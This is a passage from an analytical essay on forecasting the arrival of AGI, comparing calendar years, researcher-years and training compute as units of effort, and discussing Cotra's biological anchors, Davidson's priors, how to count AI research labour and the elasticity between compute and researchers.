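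On logarithmic scales, horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, with a similar slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they corrected for Meta's use of the same training data for small and large Llama models, which wastes some of the larger models' compute. The slope is 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

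This is the best evidence that compute matters when the date is held fixed, and it gives a rough idea of how much. Between 2019 and 2025 the longest horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. At a slope of 0.454, fivefold annual growth in training compute would account for 2.1-fold annual growth in horizons, or about 60% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Better algorithms would account for the other 40%. However, Whitfill and colleagues had only two model families to work with, and the lines flatten somewhat for the largest models. If returns to compute are falling, compute's share is smaller for those models.

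The comparison is also evidence that compute is more than a stand-in for money and attention. Investors who pay for chips also pay for researchers and data, so all of these rise together over the years. But the Llama 3.1 models all came from one company in one year, and the larger ones still did better.

Whitfill and colleagues go further and argue that better algorithms also come from compute, because researchers need it for experiments. Their equation for algorithmic progress has the same form as the research equation, with experimental compute in place of researchers:

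growth of horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

They take r, the return to research on algorithms, to be about 0.95. If training and experiments each use a constant share of a company's compute, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate halves the horizon's. When they add staff numbers to the equation and assume hiring continues as before, halving compute's growth rate cuts the horizon's by about 45% instead.

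These percentages follow from the assumptions. The main version assumes that only compute can improve algorithms, so progress has to slow when compute growth does. An equation in which algorithms improve with time would fit the same past data but predict a much smaller slowdown.

An actual slowdown in compute growth would be better evidence of whether compute drives progress. OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that AI would then reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If AI has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins. If progress depended on calendar time instead of compute, the slowdown would cause no delay.

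Progress has recently sped up more than the equation would predict from the growth in compute. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, nearly twice as fast as before. If the horizon's growth rate were strictly proportional to that of compute, compute growth would have had to rise from fivefold to about 23-fold a year. By available measures, compute has grown three- to sixfold a year. Part of the acceleration may come from developers moving compute into reinforcement learning, which used very little of it until recently, but growth in total compute does not explain the rest.

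It is not known how far extra compute can make up for a shortage of ideas. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.7. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. When it is below 1, adding more of one input helps less and less unless the other grows too. The paper calculates that if AI research worked the same way, adding research labour while compute stayed fixed could speed up software progress at most about sixfold. If both inputs start with equal weight, the same ceiling applies to adding compute while the number of researchers stays fixed.

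### Cotra's forecast and Yudkowsky's objection

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, made the most influential forecast to use compute as its unit. She forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system, and then estimated how soon developers could afford that much. To allow for better algorithms, she assumed the amount needed would fall every year. She put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

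Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought that the whole method was wrong. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that AGI's arrival date depends on available compute, on how much people know about building AI, and on how much compute AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can chart the compute, but he says they have no good measure of the knowledge and almost no idea how the compute requirement falls as knowledge grows.

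His first example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the human brain carries out about 10¹³ operations a second and that supercomputers would match it by 2010. They did so in 2008. Moravec had expected AI to reach human level around then, but it did not.

Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given task halves every two to three years, and Yudkowsky also applies this rate to the past. It implies that a developer using 2017 methods should have been able to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, with about twice its compute. A developer using 2006 methods should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program. Yudkowsky finds this absurd, because in 2006 nobody could train networks of more than a few layers well. The winner of the 2007 Netflix Prize, a contest to predict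 film ratings, averaged the output of 107 models. Today the obvious use of that compute would be to train one large model, but nobody then had a standard way to turn extra compute into better results.

In the dialogue he wrote, an imaginary Open Philanthropy replies that its estimate at least gives a rough upper limit, since developers will use a cheaper method if they find one. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes existing methods would produce AGI given enough compute. He suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

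The objection weakens Cotra's forecast more than Davidson's prior. Cotra needs to know how much compute AGI requires, whereas Davidson spreads his uncertainty over many orders of magnitude, and someone who cannot tell which increases in compute will follow a breakthrough has reason to treat them all alike. But the objection does affect his count of failures. If the methods of the 1970s could not have used more compute, the failure to build AGI with the computers of the 1970s is little evidence of what compute can do now. Starting the count in 2010, around the time researchers learned to train large networks, leaves only 6.8 of the 17.7 orders of magnitude counted as failures and raises Davidson's forecasts for 2036 from 7% and 12% to 9% and 16%.

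### How the forecast has fared

Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The post relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the growth rates assumed by Cotra, and by Davidson in his 2023 version of Cotra's model, with those that Epoch AI had since measured. The figure for training compute in the first column is implied by the other two.

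| What grows | Assumed growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6× | 10.7× |

About three-quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, comes from algorithms. Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. She started from the rate in the ImageNet study that Davidson used for X, then deliberately slowed it down for sensible reasons. Large groups of researchers could work directly on a narrow test like ImageNet, whereas nobody could yet practise on a transformative system, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. But ImageNet was an easy task by then, with less room left for improvement, and Alexander argues that progress is faster on the hard tasks where developers are competing.

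The yearly growth rate of effective compute can change the forecast date of AGI by a decade or more. Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute, which would take 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's model is more detailed than this calculation, but the growth rate has a similar effect on it. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version, the forecast date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

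Alexander concludes that Cotra's approach was sound but that one bad input spoiled the result. He says that adding training compute had kept improving models about as much as she expected, and that nothing like the change of method Yudkowsky predicted had happened. He knows of only two sharp bends in the trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons around 2024, when models started to use much more compute to answer each question. He considers the second too small to explain the error.

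Other commentators blame the method. They regard reasoning models as the kind of change in how AI uses compute that Yudkowsky had in mind. They also object to Cotra's averaging. Averaging helps when every estimate is a reasonable attempt to measure the same thing, but one of hers was the computation done by every animal over the course of evolution, nearly all of it by nematodes (tiny worms). Astral Codex Ten replies that the highest and lowest estimates cancel, and that the date hardly changes if only the most plausible estimate is kept, the one based on a human brain working on tasks of hours to days. This defends the date better than the method, because two poor estimates on opposite sides of a good one cancel only by luck.

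The forecast has not been fully checked. Crox's comparison tests how fast effective compute grew, but nobody will know how much of it AGI needs until someone builds AGI. Alexander calls the 2050s too late because most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but that only compares one forecast with others. The record does support Yudkowsky's view of where the forecast was likely to go wrong. Cotra came fairly close on compute, which was easy to chart, and missed badly on how quickly people would learn to use it. But Yudkowsky was too pessimistic in thinking that nobody could put a useful number on that learning.

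Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra's model used single values for important inputs such as algorithmic progress. If she had used a range for algorithmic progress that included threefold growth, her forecast would have put more probability on early dates.

### The exchange rate, five years on

Faster algorithmic progress lowers Davidson's compute forecast, because it raises X, his exchange rate between compute and research. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and research grows by 11% a year, efficiency doubles 1.58 times a year and research 0.15 times. Dividing the first by the second gives an X of about 10.5, instead of 5. The table shows the forecasts from the end of 2020 with the rest of his method unchanged. Its first row uses his original inputs.

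| Algorithms improve each year | Research grows each year | X | AGI by 2036, $100 million run | AGI by 2036, $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 11% | 5 | 7% | 12% |
| 3× | 11% | 10.5 | 4.2% | 7.7% |
| 3× | 25% | 4.9 | 7% | 12% |
| 16× | 11% | 27 | 2.0% | 3.7% |

An X of 10.5 gives an average of 6%, below the 8% for researcher-years. The forecast with the cheaper run is the same as the calendar-year forecast. Research growth of 25% a year would restore Davidson's original numbers, because the same efficiency gains would be spread over twice as many doublings of research. But total researcher-years have probably grown by only 10% to 16% a year since 2012, so getting to 25% would require counting a much narrower and faster-growing group.

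The last row uses the low end of MIRI's estimate of how fast developers catch up with existing models. It gives the lowest forecast in the table, although algorithms that improved sixteenfold a year would surely bring AGI closer.

The paradox comes from the order of Davidson's steps. He first uses other fields to estimate the chance that a doubling of research produces AGI, and then works out how much compute that research is worth. Suppose that a doubling of research has a 5% chance. If the resulting algorithms save as much as five doublings of compute, each doubling of compute gets about a 1% chance. If they save as much as ten, each gets about 0.5%. Compute is as useful as before, but its estimated chance falls because research is more productive. The compute forecast also counts only FLOP, so it leaves out the gains from better algorithms. Cotra's model includes them, which is why the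 same correction moved her date earlier.

The measurements of algorithmic progress determine only the ratio between the value of research and the value of compute, so a forecaster could just as well keep the value of compute fixed and raise the value of research. In a note to the edition that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson says that X can also be read as the number of doublings of compute in AI that equal one doubling of research in a typical field. On that reading, fast progress in AI algorithms is no reason to raise X, because it is evidence about AI researchers and not about typical ones. It suggests instead that a doubling of research is worth more in AI than elsewhere, which would raise the researcher-year forecast above 8% and leave the compute forecast unchanged. This reading seems better, because fast progress in a field then doesn't lower the forecast for that field.

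Either way, X is very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues use the slope from their two model families to estimate that algorithms, including those for the later stages of training, improve 3.5-fold a year, but their 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If research grows by 11% a year, that interval corresponds to an X between 6 and 35.

X may not even be constant. If compute and research substitute for each other no more easily than capital and labour do in American factories, every tenfold rise in compute relative to research multiplies X by about 2.5. Compute has grown far faster than the research workforce, so each doubling of compute would add less to progress than the one before until the number of researchers caught up.

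## Do AI systems that do research count as researchers?

The number of AI researchers could quickly catch up with compute if it included AI systems. For most of the field's history, nobody had to decide whether to include them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, but its agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. AI systems write most of the code at the leading companies, so anyone adding up researcher-years for 2026 has to decide whether and how to count that work.

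### Three ways to count AI labour

In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues write that some observers take this change as evidence that fully automated AI research is on the way, while others see it as an ordinary extension of how people already work with software.

Anyone who regards AI as ordinary software should count only people. Programmers have relied for decades on compilers, which translate their instructions into machine code, and nobody counts compilers as researchers. The research equation can already account for better tools, since a positive φ means that past progress makes each researcher more productive. A forecaster who raises φ to allow for AI's help and also adds AI systems to L, the number of researchers, counts the same help twice.

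Another option is to count AI labour by the human work it replaces. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives an exact way to do this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an article about one of Anthropic's largest models. A company has a fourfold "serial labour acceleration" if it would be equally happy to keep its AI assistance or to give it all up and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. A thousand researchers at that company would then count as four thousand.

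Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that working faster is worth more than hiring because it causes no crowding. If the crowding exponent λ is between 0.4 and 0.75, a company would need 22 to 316 times as many people to match a tenfold gain in everyone's speed. With Davidson's λ of 1, it would need ten times as many.

The person in isolation also cannot count AI systems by the human work they replace, because that requires knowing what the systems can do.

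A forecaster could instead work from the compute that AI systems run on. By Carlsmith's estimate, an H100 chip is about as fast as a human brain. If each chip counts as one brain and runs day and night, it works 8,760 hours a year, the same as 4.4 people working 2,000 hours each.

The three options give very different totals. Suppose people have done 10,100 researcher-years of work in a field, and next year its 1,110 researchers will use 10,000 chips to run AI systems that make each researcher 2.83 times as fast.

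| How the forecaster counts AI labour | Researcher-years added next year | 1% trials added |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (people only) | 1,110 | 10.5 |
| By the human work it replaces | 3,140 | 27 |
| By its compute, with one chip as one brain | 44,900 | 170 |

The bottom row depends almost entirely on the assumption that a chip as fast as a brain can do the same work, which is false of chips running today's software. A forecaster can avoid converting chips into researchers by leaving AI labour in the compute total and counting only people as researchers. But Davidson's measure of compute would then miss AI labour, because a chip running a research assistant adds nothing to the record for a single system.

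### Why code is a poor measure of effort

Code is the easiest part of AI's work to count. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If eight times the code meant eight times the research, the field in the example would add 8,880 researcher-years and 63 trials.

The increase in code is real. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief ordered them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, when they began to use AI. Their output kept rising as they used it more, and reached roughly double in the tenth month. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat.

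But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on what other companies can expect, because the company they studied gave its developers unlimited AI tools and encouraged them to experiment.

Much of the extra code written with AI never reaches users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match either. A forecaster would conclude that programmers were doing up to 2.8 times as much work if they measured effort by coding activity, but 1.3 times as much if they measured it by releases.

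Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, has worked out what Anthropic's eightfold increase implies for research as a whole. He treats research output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments. If code output rises by a factor M and everything else stays the same, then

increase in research output = M^β,

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. He sets β at one half, so eight times the code gives √8, or 2.83 times the research.

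The increase in research barely depends on how easily researchers can substitute code for other work. If they could do so easily, they would now spend most of their time coding, and producing code about five times as fast would explain the eightfold output. If they could hardly do so at all, they would have moved their time to other tasks, and they would have to produce code at least 23 times as fast. Across that range, the increase in research stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

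The quality of the code matters more. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa calculates that a factor of 1.83, his rough central value, would lower the increase in research to about twofold if AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. People also use AI to write code they would not have written by hand, such as a diagram of every task in a project. For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they create with AI, instead of how long the same tasks would have taken without it. Kwa's central estimate is a 2.5-fold increase, and he says some of his colleagues disagree.

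The software releases suggest an even lower β of about 0.25, because a 2.8-fold rise in activity produces only a 1.3-fold rise in releases. At that value, eight times the code gives only 1.7 times the research. Releases by ordinary programmers are a loose guide to research at an AI company, but activity probably grows faster than results there too.

### Has research become faster?

Measuring the pace of progress avoids having to judge code. METR sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's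 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but outsiders cannot check the guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

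Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the labour. Cotra reasons that if AI speeds up algorithmic progress but not the growth of training compute, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experimental compute matter equally to algorithmic progress, and compute has not sped up, labour must have grown by a factor of four to nine, the square of that speedup. Because faster progress has already used up some of the easy ideas, she thinks the factor today may be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

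Kwa estimates that his 2.83-fold increase in researchers' output would make overall progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is close to what METR found. The labour figures still differ widely, because a small difference in the pace of progress corresponds to a large difference in labour. In the example, using an uplift of 10 instead of 2.83 raises next year's count from 27 trials to 75.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. Yet on 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities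 (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up progress. The October finding is more useful for forecasting because it rests on a measured rate.

Some of the acceleration at Anthropic may not be due to AI labour. Epoch AI found that progress has sped up on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models. A new kind of model could speed up progress even if people did all the research. METR also thinks that factors other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

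AI systems are still better at some parts of research than others. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reports that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train models on tasks with answers a computer can check, but a computer can't check the choice of a research direction. If good judgement is the scarcest part of research, a tenfold gain in coding may add little, and no single multiplier describes how many researchers AI systems are worth.

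### How fast could AI labour grow?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse measure AI labour by the number of AI systems that developers have enough compute to run. Each year, the compute available for running them was growing about 2.5-fold and the compute needed to run a system of a given ability was falling about tenfold, so the number of copies could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. At these rates, AI labour equal to 1% of human research would reach 25% a year later and more than six times human research the year after that.

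MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research progress grows more slowly than labour. With λ between 0.4 and 0.75, 25 times the labour would make research about 4 to 11 times as fast, which is still a very large change for one year.

The weaker step is the assumption that a copy of an AI system can replace a researcher. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), argue that research jobs involve much more than abstract reasoning, so AI that could do all of that work could also do most other jobs. METR's failed evaluations fit this criticism. A million copies of a system that cannot judge which experiments are worth running are not a research team, so the 25-fold rate measures growth in research effort only once AI systems can do the whole job. Critics also object that the copies would need more compute for their experiments.

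### When progress raises effort

AI labour is unlike any earlier research workforce because its size depends on how well the research goes. A one-off gain is easy to count. If AI makes researchers 2.83 times as fast and then stops improving, the field in the example adds 27 trials in the first year, 23 in the second and 21 in the third, and the yearly number slowly returns to 10.5. In total, the gain produces about 105 extra trials.

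But AI systems that do AI research create a feedback loop, which Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

The research equation shows when the loop accelerates. Suppose each doubling of AI technology raises research labour by θ doublings, in addition to any hiring. With returns to research of r, each doubling of total research then raises labour by p doublings, where

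p = θ × r.

If p is below 1, the growth rate of total research settles at 1/(1 − p) times what it would be without the loop. With a workforce that grows by 11% a year, a p of 0.5 gives 21 trials a year instead of 10.5, and a p of 0.9 gives 105. If p is above 1, total research grows faster and faster even if nobody hires another person. At a p of 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before, so if the first took a year, all the later ones together would take less than two and a half years. Some physical limit would stop real research from growing this way long before then.

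Counting only human researchers stops working when p is above 1. Davidson treats every 1% increase in total research as an equal trial, and his reason for doing so requires the exponent φ in the research equation to be below 1. If the total includes only people, better AI raises that exponent to φ + θ. This is above 1 when p is above 1, so equal percentage increases in human research bring larger and larger gains. If the total includes AI labour, φ keeps its old value and the 1% trials still make sense.

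The 2026 measurements give estimates of p both below and above 1. If researchers' speed-up built up over a single year in which effective compute grew 15-fold, Kwa's figure of 2.83 implies a θ of about 0.4, and Cotra's figure of ten implies about 0.85. With r between 1 and 1.3, as in the estimates based on the staff of leading companies, p is between 0.4 and 1.1. One year of data can't show whether θ will stay the same, and this calculation doesn't account for any shortage of compute for experiments.

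After METR's assessment, Davidson thinks that capable AI adds much more research labour than he had believed, but he still considers a shortage of compute plausible and writes that it "could go either way". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are more confident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect that in 2027 a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before the assessment, the one who expected the fastest progress gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

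The loop matters for Davidson's formula because nearly all AI labour lies in the present and the future. Under steady growth, his researcher-year forecast for 2036 could never exceed 20%. That limit no longer holds if AI labour is counted, because AI labour adds almost nothing to the years before 2023.

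## How can the three units be combined?

A forecaster who cannot decide between calendar years, researcher-years and compute can give some weight to each. In his final estimate, Davidson starts with 30% on each unit and 10% on AGI being impossible. This gives about an 8% chance that AGI arrives by 2036.

He chose the weights by intuition. Counting researchers or compute uses more information about AI research than counting years, but it also takes more speculative steps, and he thought these considerations roughly balanced. His cautious version puts 50% on years, 30% on researcher-years, nothing on compute and 20% on AGI being impossible. With cautious values for the other inputs, that gives 1%. His bold version puts 10% on years and 40% each on researcher-years and compute, which gives 18%.

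### Updating the weights

The weights have to change as time passes without AGI. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives equal weight to calendar years and researcher-years, with Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 and 11% growth in research. Under the calendar-year rule, the chance of getting through the 64 years to 2020 without AGI was 299/363, or 82%. Under the researcher-year rule those years count as 159 typical years, so the chance was 299/458, or 65%. By Bayes' theorem, the weight on researcher-years at the end of 2020 is

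0.5 × 0.65 / (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.82) = 44%.

The combined forecast for 2036 then falls from 6.1% to 5.9%. Davidson repeats the calculation with other rules, always starting from 50% on calendar years and, when the unit is compute, assuming a $100 billion training run by 2036.

| Rule paired with calendar years | Its weight at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, weights left at 50% | AGI by 2036, weights updated |
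|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years, 11% growth, from 1956 | 44% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Researcher-years, 21% growth, from 1956 | 38% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Researcher-years, 21% growth, from 2000 | 48% | 9.9% | 9.7% |
| Compute, X = 5, from 1956 | 43% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| Compute, X = 1, from 1956 | 23% | 13% | 8.3% |
| Compute, evolution anchor, from 10²¹ FLOP | 55% | 13% | 14% |

The compute rule with an X of 1 loses the most weight. It has only about 5.5 orders of magnitude of virtual failures, and compute had already grown by 17.7 by 2020, so the rule implied a 76% chance that AGI would have arrived by then. The evolution anchor gains weight because it counts so few failures. (The formula gives 52% for that row, slightly below Davidson's figure.)

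Davidson once thought updating the weights was optional, but he changed his mind because fixed weights lead to contradictions. Suppose a button either has a 50% chance of making a sound on each press or never makes one, and both possibilities are equally likely. With fixed weights, the chance of a sound is 25% on every press, which gives a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so the answer can't be above 50%. Updating after each silent press gives the correct figure, 44%.

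Applying the same method to Davidson's full set of starting weights gives 33% on calendar years, 26% on researcher-years, 28% on compute and 13% on impossibility at the end of 2020. The forecast probability of AGI by 2036 is then 7.4%, compared with 7.6% without updating. Compute loses little weight because Davidson puts half of its 30% on the evolution anchor, which has a late start date. A forecaster who wants the record of failure to count for more has to question that date.

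The starting weights should reflect what seemed plausible in 1956. Someone who gives compute a low starting weight because AGI has not arrived, and then updates the weights for the same reason, counts that evidence twice.

### One measure of effort

An average of three forecasts expresses doubt about which input matters. It does not describe a world where researchers and compute both matter, which is surely closer to the truth. Davidson suggests, as future work, defining a trial as a 1% increase in a joint measure:

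effort = L^α × C^(1−α)

Here L is research labour, C is compute and α is a number between 0 and 1. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. If α is one half, a hundredfold increase in compute raises effort tenfold.

Davidson's exchange rate between research and compute already implies a value for α, since X = α/(1−α). An X of 5 gives an α of five-sixths. He leaves open how to set the first-trial probability, but one simple way is to keep the 5.5 orders of magnitude of research that served as virtual failures before, and to count five orders of magnitude of compute as one of research. Total research grew by 2.9 orders of magnitude from 1956 to 2020, and the growth in compute was worth another 3.5. The 16 years to 2036 add 1.4 with a $100 million training run and 2.0 with a $100 billion one, so the forecasts are

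1.4 / (5.5 + 6.4 + 1.4) = 10% and 2.0 / (5.5 + 6.4 + 2.0) = 14%.

Both are higher than the separate forecasts for researcher-years (8%) and compute (7% and 12%), because growth in either input now brings AGI closer.

The value of α is very uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that if a company spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of the budget. It cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. An α of one third would raise the two forecasts to 14% and 23%.

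### When one input grows much faster

In the Cobb-Douglas form, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies effort by the same factor, however few researchers there are to use it. That is hard to believe of a laboratory with a million chips and one researcher. The constant-elasticity form allows for the difficulty:

effort = [γ × C^ρ + (1−γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, and γ sets the importance of compute. At σ = 1 this becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula. If compute and the number of researchers both start at 1 and γ is one half, the table shows how much effort grows when only compute increases.

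| σ | Compute × 10 | Compute × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

If σ is below 1, the scarce input limits the total, however much the other grows. At σ = 0.5, the first tenfold increase in compute adds about 60 of Davidson's 1% trials and the second adds only 9. If σ is above 1, the fast-growing input eventually accounts for nearly all of the total.

The choice between units therefore depends largely on σ. Because compute has grown far faster than the number of researchers, a forecaster should count mainly researcher-years if σ is well below 1 and mainly compute if it is well above 1. The rule could reverse if AI systems come to do most of the research, because labour might then grow faster than the compute available for experiments.

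### Can AI companies replace researchers with compute?

The only direct estimate of σ for AI companies comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each company buys the cheapest mix of people and compute for the research it wants to do. Under that assumption, a company uses more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and they estimate σ from the size of that response.

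In the first version, σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. That makes compute a very good substitute for researchers.

Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest models, so every useful experiment takes more compute as models grow. They replace research compute with the number of such experiments a company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. In this version σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

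The two versions lead to opposite interpretations of the same spending. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Since the price of a FLOP was falling, they seem to have been switching to the cheaper input. But the price of a near-frontier experiment was rising faster than wages, so they could also have been paying more for something they could not do without.

The data cannot settle which version is right, because companies rarely publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction, and they warn that it could badly distort their second estimate. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps to explain why that equation fits so well. The figure of a third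 is doubtful, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Using the wrong fraction would distort the results only if the true fraction changed over the decade.

Whitfill and Wu report that their results hold up under several checks, but one check weakens the first version considerably. When they calculate compute prices differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing below 1. Restricting the data to 2020 onwards gives 1.49. Companies with more productive researchers may pay higher wages and use more compute per person, which would look like substitution. Using local wages to correct for this leaves both estimates roughly unchanged.

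Later work has not produced a better estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a σ of 0.61 for substitution between research tasks, taken from Epoch AI's GATE model, and considers values from 0 to 0.83. Earlier models of AI-driven growth used values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how capital and labour replace each other in the wider economy. These numbers are assumptions about AI research, and the model leaves out compute for experiments, the input that Whitfill and Wu studied.

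*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and proposes that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute their research teams get. A cheaper version would vary only the amount of AI labour. The cheapest would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Until someone tries this, σ = 1 is a sensible middle value, but the error from using it grows as the gap between the two inputs widens.

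### Growth that the first-trial probability already includes

Combining units makes it easier to count the same growth twice. Davidson recommends putting more weight on calendar years for anyone who has already factored fast growth into their first-trial probability.

If the comparison fields grew as fast as AI, the researcher-year rule should give the same forecast as the calendar-year rule. Someone who thinks this is 50% likely should therefore move half of the researcher-year weight to calendar years. With Davidson's other weights unchanged, this lowers the forecast for 2036 from 7.4% to 6.8%.

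The joint measure has the same problem with equipment. Researchers in other fields also got better tools each year, so part of the growth in AI's compute is ordinary. If the typical field's equipment grew by 4.3% a year, like its workforce, the forecast with the cheaper training run would fall from 10.4% to 9.6%. Many of those fields used computers too, so the right correction may be larger.

### Effort that follows progress

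People and money moved into AI partly because AI systems had begun to work, so rising effort is itself some evidence of progress. Counting effort in any of the three units leaves this evidence out, an omission Davidson acknowledges.

The size of the missing update depends on how well investors judge the technology. Suppose they are twice as likely to pay for a huge training run if AGI will arrive by 2036 than if it won't. A forecaster who started at 8% should then move to 15% on seeing such a run. If investors are five times as likely, the forecaster should move to 30%. But investors also follow fashion. They put a lot of money into AI in the early 1980s and had withdrawn most of it by the end of the decade, so the lower ratio seems safer.

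It is unclear whether the person in isolation may make this inference, because a sudden rise in annual effort is evidence about results they are not supposed to know. Strictly, the rule against using expert opinion should also cover investors' opinions. It is cleaner to make the inference after setting the prior, as long as the forecaster counts the investors' enthusiasm only once.

How spending responds to the chance of success also affects forecasts of future effort, but Davidson leaves this out by giving equal weight to a $100 million run and a $100 billion run. Suppose each order of magnitude of compute has either a 1% or a 5% chance of producing AGI, and both are equally likely. If spending is unrelated to which chance is correct, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 13%. If companies spend $100 billion when the chance is 5% and $100 million when it is 1%, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 15%, because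 the extra trials happen when each is most likely to succeed.

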